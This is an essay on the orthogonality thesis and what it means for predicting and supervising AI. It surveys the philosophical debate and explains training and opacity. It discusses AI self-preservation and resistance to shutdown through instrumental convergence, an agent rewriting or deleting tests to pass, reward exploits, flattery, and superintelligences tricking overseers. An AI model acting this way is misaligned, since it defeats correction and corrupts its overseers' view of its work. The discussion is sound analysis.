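# What the orthogonality of intelligence and goals means for predicting and supervising AI

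## The basic ideas of intelligence, goals, supervision and opacity

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point of the graph. If he is right, people can't tell what an AI system will use its capabilities for just from knowing that it is very capable. That is one reason people give for keeping humans involved in training AI systems and supervising them afterwards. How much this involvement achieves depends on how well those humans can understand the system.

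### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition has no moral content, so a person who plans a pointless or cruel project superbly is intelligent in this sense, though few would call her wise, and Bostrom leaves open whether she is fully rational. He also treats intelligence as having levels, which is a simplification for current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, calls current capabilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on a hard benchmark and fail at a basic task.

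A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps it reach another goal. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone files for its own sake. People file because the trouble caused by not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they care about, whether that is family or collecting stamps. A stranger can therefore predict that a taxpayer will probably file without knowing her final goals, but can't infer those goals from the fact that she filed.

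Bostrom generalises the tax return example into what he calls instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. The standard example is staying in operation. Even a system whose final goal isn't survival may have reason to keep running, because it can do little for its goal once it is switched off. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that systems will be corrigible by default.

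To predict what a system will do, we need only a thin sense of "goal": a system pursues an outcome if its behaviour keeps tending towards that outcome as circumstances vary, and finds another route when something blocks the usual one. Some writers would object to saying that machines pursue anything. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines only execute processes and do not decide, choose or act. We can predict a system's behaviour without settling whether they are right.

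### How developers make a model

The programmers of an old chess program wrote a formula for what made one position better than another, so anyone who could read the code could tell what the program was for. Developers instead make current AI models by deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples.

The thing that learns is a neural network: layers of simple units with connections between them, each connection having a strength, or weight. Write w for the list of all the weights and L(w) for the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right ones on the training examples. The basic step of training is

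w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

where ∇L(w_old) collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers pick. Each step nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of a vast number of such steps.

A language model's training starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet specialised for a particular task. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

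After that, or alternating with it, developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers also train many recent models to write out their working before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. They often wrap the finished model in software that lets it use tools and take a series of actions towards an objective, and people then call it an agent.

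No one writes a goal into the machine line by line at any point in this sequence. Developers choose the data, the reward and when to stop. They also describe in ordinary prose how they want a model to behave, and they may train the model on that description or place it in front of every conversation. The description influences the weights or the output as other text does, but the computer does not execute it like code.

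What the designers want, what the reward measures, and what the trained system ends up pursuing can differ. Suppose designers want a chatbot to give true answers and reward it when raters like its answers. Raters sometimes like flattery. The trained chatbot might aim at truth, approval, or some mixture that fit the training cases. If it pursues something other than what its designers or users intend, it is misaligned.

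Bostrom noted early on that his orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a powerful system a goal of one's choosing. He did list designers' skill as one basis for predicting what an agent will do. If they can engineer a stable goal into an agent, one can predict that the agent will pursue it. Deep learning casts doubt on whether designers can do this.

### Teachers and supervisors

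In the broad sense, a human in the loop is a person whose judgement is part of how a system learns or acts. During training, a teacher labels data, writes sample answers, marks the better of two outputs or vetoes a move the system was about to make, and her judgements end up changing the weights. An operational supervisor oversees a system already in use. Her judgement affects the case before her but does not by itself change the weights.

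Teaching an AI system still takes a great deal of human labour, though some methods reduce it. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is generated by algorithms or simulations. With a verifiable reward, an automatic check scores each output instead of a human judge, though people still have to decide what it checks.

Supervisors can approve each act before it happens, watch it and keep the power to stop it, or review the record afterwards. Wood and Rebera, whose main concern is military AI, use "human in the loop" only for a person who must approve an act and "human on the loop" for one who watches and can intervene. In their example, security software that looks for threats on camera flags an unarmed person. If an officer has to decide what happens next, she looks at the footage, sees no weapon and does not act on the mistake. If the same software is part of a weapon that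 selects and attacks targets by itself, beyond the range of any operator's connection, nobody can stop the attack.

Approval does not always work as well as the example suggests. Wood and Rebera point out that being in or on the loop does not guarantee that a supervisor can intervene. No human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, for example. A supervisor may also understand the system poorly or have automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine's output.

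People also gradually change how they supervise a tool as they get used to it. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which includes figures on Claude Code, its agent for writing software. As users gained experience, they tended to stop reviewing each action and let the agent run, but they also interrupted it more often. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. These changes look like a move from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the rise in interruptions does not show that users interrupted at the right moments.

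Reviewing an AI's action afterwards cannot undo it, but the review can inform the next round of training. Developers commonly collect user feedback and performance figures after release and use them to fine-tune the model again.

### Opacity

All of these people have to judge a system from what they can see of it. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is lack of expertise, since reading code and models is a specialist skill. The third is a mismatch between how these models compute, by adjusting enormous numbers of weights together, and how people reason, in a few steps with concepts they can name. Disclosure would end the secrecy and education would provide the expertise, but the mismatch would remain. It matters most for supervising AI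 because even people with full access to a system cannot tell why it did what it did. Interpretability research tries to narrow the mismatch by studying a model's internal activity to learn how it works.

Wood and Rebera add a practical difficulty that doesn't fit neatly under any of Burrell's sources of opacity. An engineer who could in principle understand any part of a network may never get through all of it, because it has too many weights and connections, or because the developers retrain the model within weeks and make her review obsolete.

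The philosophical literature on opacity goes back largely to work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. A colleague's spreadsheet may be opaque to her only until she has studied it, whereas a simulation with more arithmetic than any human could check is essentially opaque.

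Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it unclear what the definition counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at a given date, they are few enough that a scientist can know something about each, and the simulation is no longer opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, it is doubtful that anyone needs to know them. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also treats opacity as a matter of degree.

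Beisbart's version is more useful for supervision, because an officer who must approve an action needs to know why the system proposed it, and she cannot learn that from a list of multiplications. His version also shows how a trained network differs from a simulation. Climate scientists cannot check the arithmetic of their simulation, but they wrote the equations it solves, whereas nobody wrote the function that a network computes. Humphreys later used the term "representational opacity" for networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that part of this problem is that no one can tell how the model represents its subject.

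Researchers disagree about whether better observers would make AI systems less opaque. Ramón Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts, including Burrell's and Humphreys's, trace opacity to the observer's limits, when some of it has another origin. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, attribute part of the difficulty to training itself. They distinguish knowing why a network gives an output from understanding how it learned, and argue that even designers who can inspect the whole training process may not understand how the network learned. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side. Feedback within the optimisation and sensitivity to the training data add to the problem, and since learning depends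 on these properties, some of the opacity may be irreducible. Their analysis concerns fairly simple networks that learn from labelled examples. A natural extrapolation is that a complete record of a language model's training might still leave its developers unable to explain why it acquired one goal and not another.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

Wood and Rebera are surely right that opacity makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, but "unpredictable" can describe several situations. An agent instructed to make a piece of software pass its tests can serve as an example.

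- Its users may not know the goal. Perhaps the agent pursues working software, perhaps only the passing mark. On easy jobs the two look the same.
- They may know the goal but not the means. If it is after the passing mark, it might repair the code, rewrite the tests or do something that nobody thought of. A strong chess program is unpredictable in this way to a weaker player, who can foresee that she will lose but not by which moves.
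- Its behaviour may vary from one attempt to the next. With the same instructions, the agent repairs the code today and deletes the test tomorrow. Some researchers measure this as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts, as opposed to one consistent mistake.

The orthogonality thesis directly concerns only a supervisor's ignorance of an agent's goal. Other kinds of ignorance have different remedies. Running the agent a hundred times will show how much its behavior varies, but even a hundred identical runs may fit two different goals equally well. A supervisor who knows the goal but not how the agent will pursue it can still forbid certain outcomes. Without knowing the goal, the supervisor may not know which outcomes to forbid.

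Understanding how a system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what it will do. Most people can predict a pocket calculator perfectly without knowing how it works, but nobody can say which way the ball on the roof will roll, even though the physics is well understood. Bostrom accordingly thought that prediction may be possible even for minds that are partly opaque to human analysis.

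### From the thesis to the supervisor

The case for human supervision that starts from orthogonality runs through four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Capability does not settle goals. As a claim about what is possible in principle, this is a matter for philosophical argument. Formal models can show what remains predictable about an agent when its goal is unknown. Neither can establish which goals training tends to produce, and a thesis about possible minds might be true while the systems people actually build cluster in one corner of the graph.
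2. A system must therefore get its goals from something other than its capability, which for current models means from training. Experiments can test this: researchers vary the data or the reward and observe what the trained model then pursues, above all in situations unlike the training ones.
3. Human supervision is one way to supply or correct goals. For teachers, the evidence comes from theory and from experiments in which people give feedback to a learning system. For supervisors, it comes from studies of people overseeing automated systems at work. Success in one job is weak evidence about the other. Nor does the claim make human judgement the only route, since automatic checks shape goals too.
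4. Opacity limits what supervision can do. The direct test is to give investigators a model with a flaw or a goal that the experimenters already know about, and to see whether they can find it.

Incident reports show what happened when AI agents encountered safeguards in real use, which laboratory studies cannot do, but they seldom show how often nothing went wrong. Surveys measure what people fear or expect, which matters for policy but is poor evidence of what AI systems will do.

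## The philosophical case for the orthogonality thesis and against it

### Bostrom's claim and its exceptions

Bostrom starts from the premise that human minds are a small part of the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains had nearly the same structure. An artificial mind need not resemble either of them. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has since become the standard example, and much of the philosophical dispute is over whether such an agent could be highly intelligent.

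Bostrom qualifies the thesis with the words "more or less", both for the level of intelligence and for the final goal, so it allows exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated set of goals, or the processing power to connect them with its decisions. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't apply to a very capable agent with a simple and harmful goal, which is the case that worries people.

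An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would find out what is good, and that knowing it would move the agent to act accordingly. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone and that action always requires some desire as well. If he was right, the objection fails, because an agent could believe that making paperclips is worthless and still have no desire to stop. Philosophers continue to dispute Hume's view, however, and Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

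- The agent may have standing desires so strong that they override whatever its moral beliefs move it to do.
- Great intelligence may not bring those particular beliefs with it.
- Engineers may be able to build a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and still direct it at any goal they like.

These are only sketches, and he does not demonstrate that any such agent is possible. But they make clear that an opponent must refute Hume and also show that every highly intelligent system would form the motivating beliefs and that no other motive could outweigh them.

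Bostrom's defence of the thesis relies heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be excellent at planning. He treats objective moral facts in the same way. Even if any fully rational agent would grasp and obey them, a paperclip maximiser that is not fully rational may still predict and plan well enough to be dangerous.

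Bostrom's caveat that a chosen goal may be hard to install limits what the orthogonality thesis implies. The thesis does not show that developers can give an AI a good goal, or that a bad one is likely. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be true of some methods, but it is a separate claim about engineering, and one could reject it while accepting the thesis.

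### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to describe the agents that Bostrom says are possible. He concedes that the thesis is false when taken literally. The exceptions include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. He also sets aside goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

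He begins with ideal agents. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that gets as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. In outline, it chooses the action

a* = argmax_a Σ_h p(h) · V_R(a, h)

where h ranges over hypotheses about how the world works, p(h) is the agent's probability for h, and V_R(a, h) is the reward it can expect after action a if h is true. The subscript R stands for the rule that assigns rewards. R might reward paperclips or the relief of famine, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

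No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similarly unlimited agent with goal G that tries to design a practical AI to pursue G. If it can succeed, a practical agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies this for some G has to make the strong claim that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with that goal, and that a human society would fail even if it worked on the problem for a million years. Still, the argument depends on whether the designer can succeed. It would find the best practical agent for G, but the dispute is over whether even that agent would pursue G effectively.

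For human-level AI, he lists ways to build systems with different goals. People's goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks a human-level AI could have any goal a human can have, if only because engineers might copy that person's brain. To get beyond human goals, he turns instrumental goals into final ones. A person threatened with a gun will solve equations or put sharks into tanks without becoming any less intelligent. Designers could replace the gunman with a simple subroutine that checks progress towards a goal G and punishes the rest of the system when progress is poor. The system as a whole would then pursue G. They could also build an "anti-agent", whose single goal is to frustrate someone else's plans.

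Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman AI, since the process that produces such a system might not be able to reach every goal. He separates two ways in which it could fail. The first is convergence, in which all superintelligences that humans design would end up with one of a few goals. The second is incompleteness, a weaker claim that some large categories of goals would be out of reach. He argues against convergence on the grounds that a designer with goal G would try to preserve G in whatever it built, so convergence would have to happen even when designers foresaw it and took precautions. He also imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligence that does nothing except answer questions accurately. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle which action would best serve G and then take it, so the two together would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. He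 admits that his arguments have less force against incompleteness.

Another of Armstrong's constructions attaches a superintelligence to a large committee of human-level AIs that are devoted to a goal G and check everything the superintelligence does. If the committee can hold it to G, the combination is a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong says the construction fails if the superintelligence can trick any possible overseers. This defence of orthogonality therefore assumes that oversight works, which people who worry about the thesis are unsure of.

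He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could actually build, not to have proved it, and he thinks designers should mainly take it as a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good goals. He also argues chiefly against an extreme view, that superintelligences would all converge on a few goals. Someone could reject that view and still expect intelligence and goals to be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated in people even though some tall people are light.

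### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form holds that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it.

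He explains the difference by imagining aliens who credibly offer a person a million dollars for every paperclip she makes. She would have no special trouble working out how to make many. An agent that makes paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same problems about wire and factories, and according to the strong form, it can be at least as good at solving them as she is. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are impossible whether the agent is paid to pursue them or wants them for their own sake.

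The strong form claims more than the weak form, so more could refute it. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that this blindness made it a worse scientist than the woman whom the aliens pay. That would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Yudkowsky also accepts that the strong form would be false if agents with most goals had special difficulty ensuring that they, or the successors they build, kept pursuing those goals.

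Both forms of the thesis are about which designs are possible. Yudkowsky says explicitly that it leaves open what AI researchers will want to build, and he doesn't require every kind of system to be compatible with every goal. People easily mistake this claim about what is possible for a claim about what is likely, partly because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Armstrong's statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals can add to the confusion. It could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which he argues for, but which doesn't help predict what goals an AI will have. It could also mean that any goal is about as probable as any other, and he gives no argument for that.

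### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the orthogonality thesis is true on the right interpretation but cannot support the conclusion people usually draw from it. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

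They object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its conclusion does not follow from its premises. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning everything humans can do with their minds and more, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, meaning skill in reaching given goals.

Müller and Cannon then test whether "intelligence" could have the same meaning in both premises. If it is general in both, orthogonality looks false to them, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a system that surpasses humans at everything should be able to do so too. If it is instrumental in both, they doubt that the system would be dangerous. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board. In the dangerous scenarios, a game-playing system works out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could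 rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason beyond the game in this way would not also consider that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that nothing stops a Go-playing system from considering the proposition that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, but that the system need not conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" for the system, the proposition about promises is also false, and the system rejects it because it reasons well.

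He similarly explains why a superintelligence would rarely revise its final goal. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead would need a standard for comparing the two goals. Since its goal hasn't changed yet, it would still judge by the number of paperclips, and switching would usually lead to fewer of them.

An AI can sometimes advance its current goal by adopting a different one. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and reads its goal directly from its code. If the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the kidnapper will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser accepts because doing so results in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and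 Häggström, 2020) defines "strong" and "weak" versions of the thesis in its own way. The strong version is that more or less any intelligence and goal are compatible in any given environment, and the weak version is that they are compatible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples challenge only the strong version. The kidnapper's threat works because it can read the maximiser's goal, which human supervisors cannot yet do with the systems they oversee.

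Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), also defends the thesis against Müller and Cannon, by separating abilities from motives. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about any of it. Müller and Cannon had considered this argument. They thought the claim that moral insight can exist without moral motivation would need a substantial defence of its own, and that anyone who had one would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. For Dung, such a defence would support the thesis rather than replace it, because the thesis was always that an agent can know what is right without wanting to do it.

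On the charge of ambiguity, I​t seems that the defenders have the better of the exchange.

A system with only instrumental intelligence could still reason about switches, banks and bribes, because they all affect whether it wins. The explanation of why goals stay fixed is less secure, because it assumes the agent has one definite final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up all along.

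That answer protects the theory, but it makes "final goals stay fixed" true by definition, because an agent that revises a final goal is said never to have had it. It also means that an observer who sees only paperclips can't tell which of the two goals the agent has. Humans are another difficult case, since they seem to revise their goals all the time. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives that nobody revises, such as the need for food and oxygen, or that humans may just differ from AI systems in this respect. Häggström suspects that people change course because they lack a clear view of what they want, and leaves open whether they have final goals at all. The goals of a network that learned from human writing might be just as unsettled, in which case his mechanism would have little to preserve.

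### Moral learning and moral truth

Other critics look for a link between intelligence and morality. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suspects that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence have a common root. He points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove moral responsiveness from a generally intelligent system without seriously damaging its other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. His view is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis read literally, but it conflicts with the expectation that a superintelligence could easily lack moral goals.

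Dung replies to Railton, as to Müller and Cannon, that an agent can have moral ability without moral motivation. In Railton's case, this seems to dismiss the argument too quickly.

Responding to someone's pain can mean noticing it or being moved by it. If the common root includes being moved, then Railton is questioning the separation the reply relies on, and only evidence about how systems learn could settle the question. The evidence from psychopaths is limited because it comes from a single species whose members all develop in much the same way.

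Dung takes a more ambitious argument, that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral, from an earlier paper by Häggström. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what morality requires and be motivated to do it.

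Many specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accept or lean towards each of these premises. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of these specialists favoured moral realism and about 41% favoured internalism, against 45% for its rival, externalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

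*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a hopeful version of the realist argument, which it calls "natural alignment". If moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree on them. The paper also raises the possibility that AI will adopt the moral values that evolved in humans as part of its own view of the world. But it observes that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the rules that apply to them, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. An AI that was a moral agent in this sense could know the moral rules and still break them.

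Dung replies that the argument from internalism misunderstands internalism. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI may be neither. Even the unrestricted version does not support the argument. Consider an amoralist, perhaps a professor of ethics, who discusses right and wrong expertly but feels no inclination to act on any of it. Strict internalists accept that such people exist but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements, saying for instance that he uses "ought" in inverted commas. So if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and went on turning people into paperclips, an internalist could only conclude that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, which would not make people any safer.

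This reply seems right, and it leaves the opponent defending a much stronger claim, which Yudkowsky calls "universalist moral internalism". On this view, what is right must motivate every being that understands it. A defender would have to say that a paperclip maximiser doesn't understand morality even if it can predict very accurately everything people will say about morality. Yudkowsky knows of nobody familiar with the arguments who still holds this view, but he is a leading advocate of the orthogonality thesis and so not a neutral judge.

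Even if a superintelligence were moral, people could not rely on it to do what they want. According to *Against Coercion*, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would align itself with objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate this view. If those arguments are sound, a perfectly moral superintelligence would not protect humanity from extinction.

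### Whether any ability requires a particular goal

According to Dung, critics who raise objections of this kind can undermine the orthogonality thesis only by finding a problem-solving ability that an agent can't have, or can't learn, without a particular final goal. It isn't enough to show that intelligence brings moral knowledge.

He thinks that current AI gives some reason to doubt that such an ability exists. Reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward function, the rule that assigns the reward. Exceptions include rewards that come too rarely to learn from. If we treat the reward function as the final goal and skill at maximising it as intelligence, this is a small-scale version of the orthogonality thesis. The reward need not make sense. Game-playing systems have found exploits that let them score indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing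 the game as its makers intended.

The analogy is weakest in its step from reward to goal, because a system may pursue something other than what its reward measures, like the chatbot that learns to flatter. Dung uses "goal" in a thin sense, for a pattern in behaviour, and in his examples the pattern matches the reward. But a pattern that matches the reward in training might not match it elsewhere. His examples are therefore better evidence that great skill can go with many different rewards than that one can tell from the reward what a system will pursue.

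Playing a video game is a narrow skill, whereas a superintelligence would have to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. Dung leaves open whether only certain reward functions can produce abilities that broad. If so, they would restrict what a broadly capable system could pursue. He is also unsure how far his reasoning extends beyond reinforcement learning. He counts commercial language models as cases of reinforcement learning because developers apply it to them after pre-training. But much of their breadth comes from pre-training on human text, which is full of human values.

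### Minds that evolved or came through selection

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects to the thesis on the grounds that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. An animal's senses pick out dangers and opportunities and ignore most of the rest, rather than first forming a neutral picture of its surroundings for the animal to evaluate afterwards. He thinks that values therefore act as filters for relevance, and that no intelligence could cope with the real world without them.

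Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. His reason is the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, chess allows about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible texts. No computer could search through them all. Language models avoid the search by learning which continuations are plausible, and they learn this from texts that reflect their authors' values as well as their knowledge. Heylighen therefore puts the probability at zero that a language model, asked for a system that maximises paperclip production, would propose using human flesh as a raw material.

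Heylighen's chess example counts against his argument. Chess programs play far better than any human without examining 4 × 10^88 sequences and without any values beyond winning. They do need a filter, but it only has to pick out what matters for the game. Similarly, the frame problem gives a paperclip maximiser a reason to ignore most of the world, but this doesn't require it to care about people. Heylighen could answer that such filters work only in narrow domains and that broad intelligence needs a broad set of values. That may be true, but Dung left that question open, and the size of the search space does not settle it.

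Heylighen's claim about language models is more plausible as a claim about tendencies than as a claim of zero probability. Learning from human writing may well push a model towards human-like values, and researchers can measure whether models' preferences become more alike as their capability grows. But Heylighen also says that developers need guardrails to stop models from helping with bombs or blackmail, and that users sometimes get around them. If a model's knowledge can serve a blackmailer as well as an honest user, its knowledge is at least partly separate from its values.

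*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post by lumpenspace, raises a different objection. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but argues against expecting such a goal to survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. As an agent learns, its concepts change, and it has to keep working out what "paperclip" means in terms of its latest physics. Lumpenspace argues that a rival pursuing greater intelligence for its own sake avoids this effort and will tend to win. On this argument, the long-run tendency is towards agents that value intelligence itself, whatever happens to humans, which offers no hope that AI will adopt human values.

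Defenders of orthogonality can accept the part of this argument that says competition favours some goals over others. Their thesis is about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and it doesn't claim that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition.

The difficulty of keeping a goal is a more serious objection, because Yudkowsky accepts that a special difficulty of this sort would count against the strong form of the thesis. But lumpenspace doesn't show that the difficulty is special to goals like paperclips. An agent that pursues "more intelligence" also has to decide what counts as more as its concepts change. It also isn't clear that intelligence always wins. One reader commented on the post that ants are enormously successful, and that small agents that copy themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete very clever ones.

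Selection also could not remove a system with a crude goal if that system gained control of everything before its rivals matured. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this possibility as the crux, and argues that holding on to such power would demand unending thought. That may be true, but a system could think hard about how to defend its goal without abandoning it. The post helpfully lists findings that would count against its argument, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets through large changes in their concepts.

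If orthogonality is false, that isn't necessarily good news either. Yudkowsky reports, with some doubt about the wording, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. For example, a system that retrains itself might be able to reliably check only goals about its own sensory data.

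### Possibility without probability

One of the general arguments Yudkowsky lists for the thesis relies on the number of possible minds. If a complete description of a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that at least one mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. He admits that this argument works for any property of minds, not only for goals.

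Counting in this way can make an existence claim plausible, but a developer can't use it to predict which goals a system will have. Let P(g | i, T) be the probability that a system has final goal g, given that it has intelligence i and came from training process T. The orthogonality thesis implies only that logic doesn't rule out a nonzero probability for most pairs of i and g, so the probability could still be one in a billion or close to one.

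Even statistical independence between intelligence and goals, a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, would not determine how dangerous AI is. Independence means that P(g | i, T) = P(g | T), so once we know how a system was trained, knowing how intelligent it is doesn't help us predict its goal. This would hold whether the training method gave 99 systems in 100 the goal their designers intended or only one in 100, as long as the rate was the same at every level of intelligence.

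An AI's goals depend on the data and rewards that its developers choose for training. The number of possible minds would give a probability only if training picked a mind at random, with every description equally likely. Bostrom himself thought that people might predict an agent's behaviour from its designers' skill, from a human mind it was modelled on, or from reasons that many different goals share.

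## Formal arguments about what can be predicted when goals are unknown

### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

Bostrom argues that we can make predictions about a very intelligent agent even if the orthogonality thesis is true. He describes three ways to do so, which he calls design competence, inheritance and convergent instrumental reasons, and each requires a different kind of knowledge about the agent.

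An observer can use programmers' design competence to predict something about an agent before it exists. She needs to know who the programmers are and what goal they want the agent to have, and they need the skill to install it. If they have that skill, greater intelligence only makes the agent more resourceful in pursuing the goal. Researchers test whether developers have this skill by training models and checking what the models then pursue.

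Bostrom uses "inheritance" to mean that an agent might take over the motives of a particular human. If scientists scanned someone's brain in fine detail and ran a working copy on a computer, the copy might want what the person wanted, and it might keep some of those motives after engineers had made it far more intelligent. He urges caution, because the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt the copy's values. Inheritance applies to current language models only by loose analogy, because they learn from the writing of many people who wanted different things and are not copies of anyone's brain.

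Someone who knows nothing about where an agent came from can predict its behavior only from convergent instrumental reasons. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to have reason to stay in operation, keep those goals unchanged, improve their reasoning and technology, and acquire resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent a use for more resources. An agent that wants 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count, since each check makes a mistake slightly less likely. It would go on checking for as long as it had nothing better to do. This kind of prediction should work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

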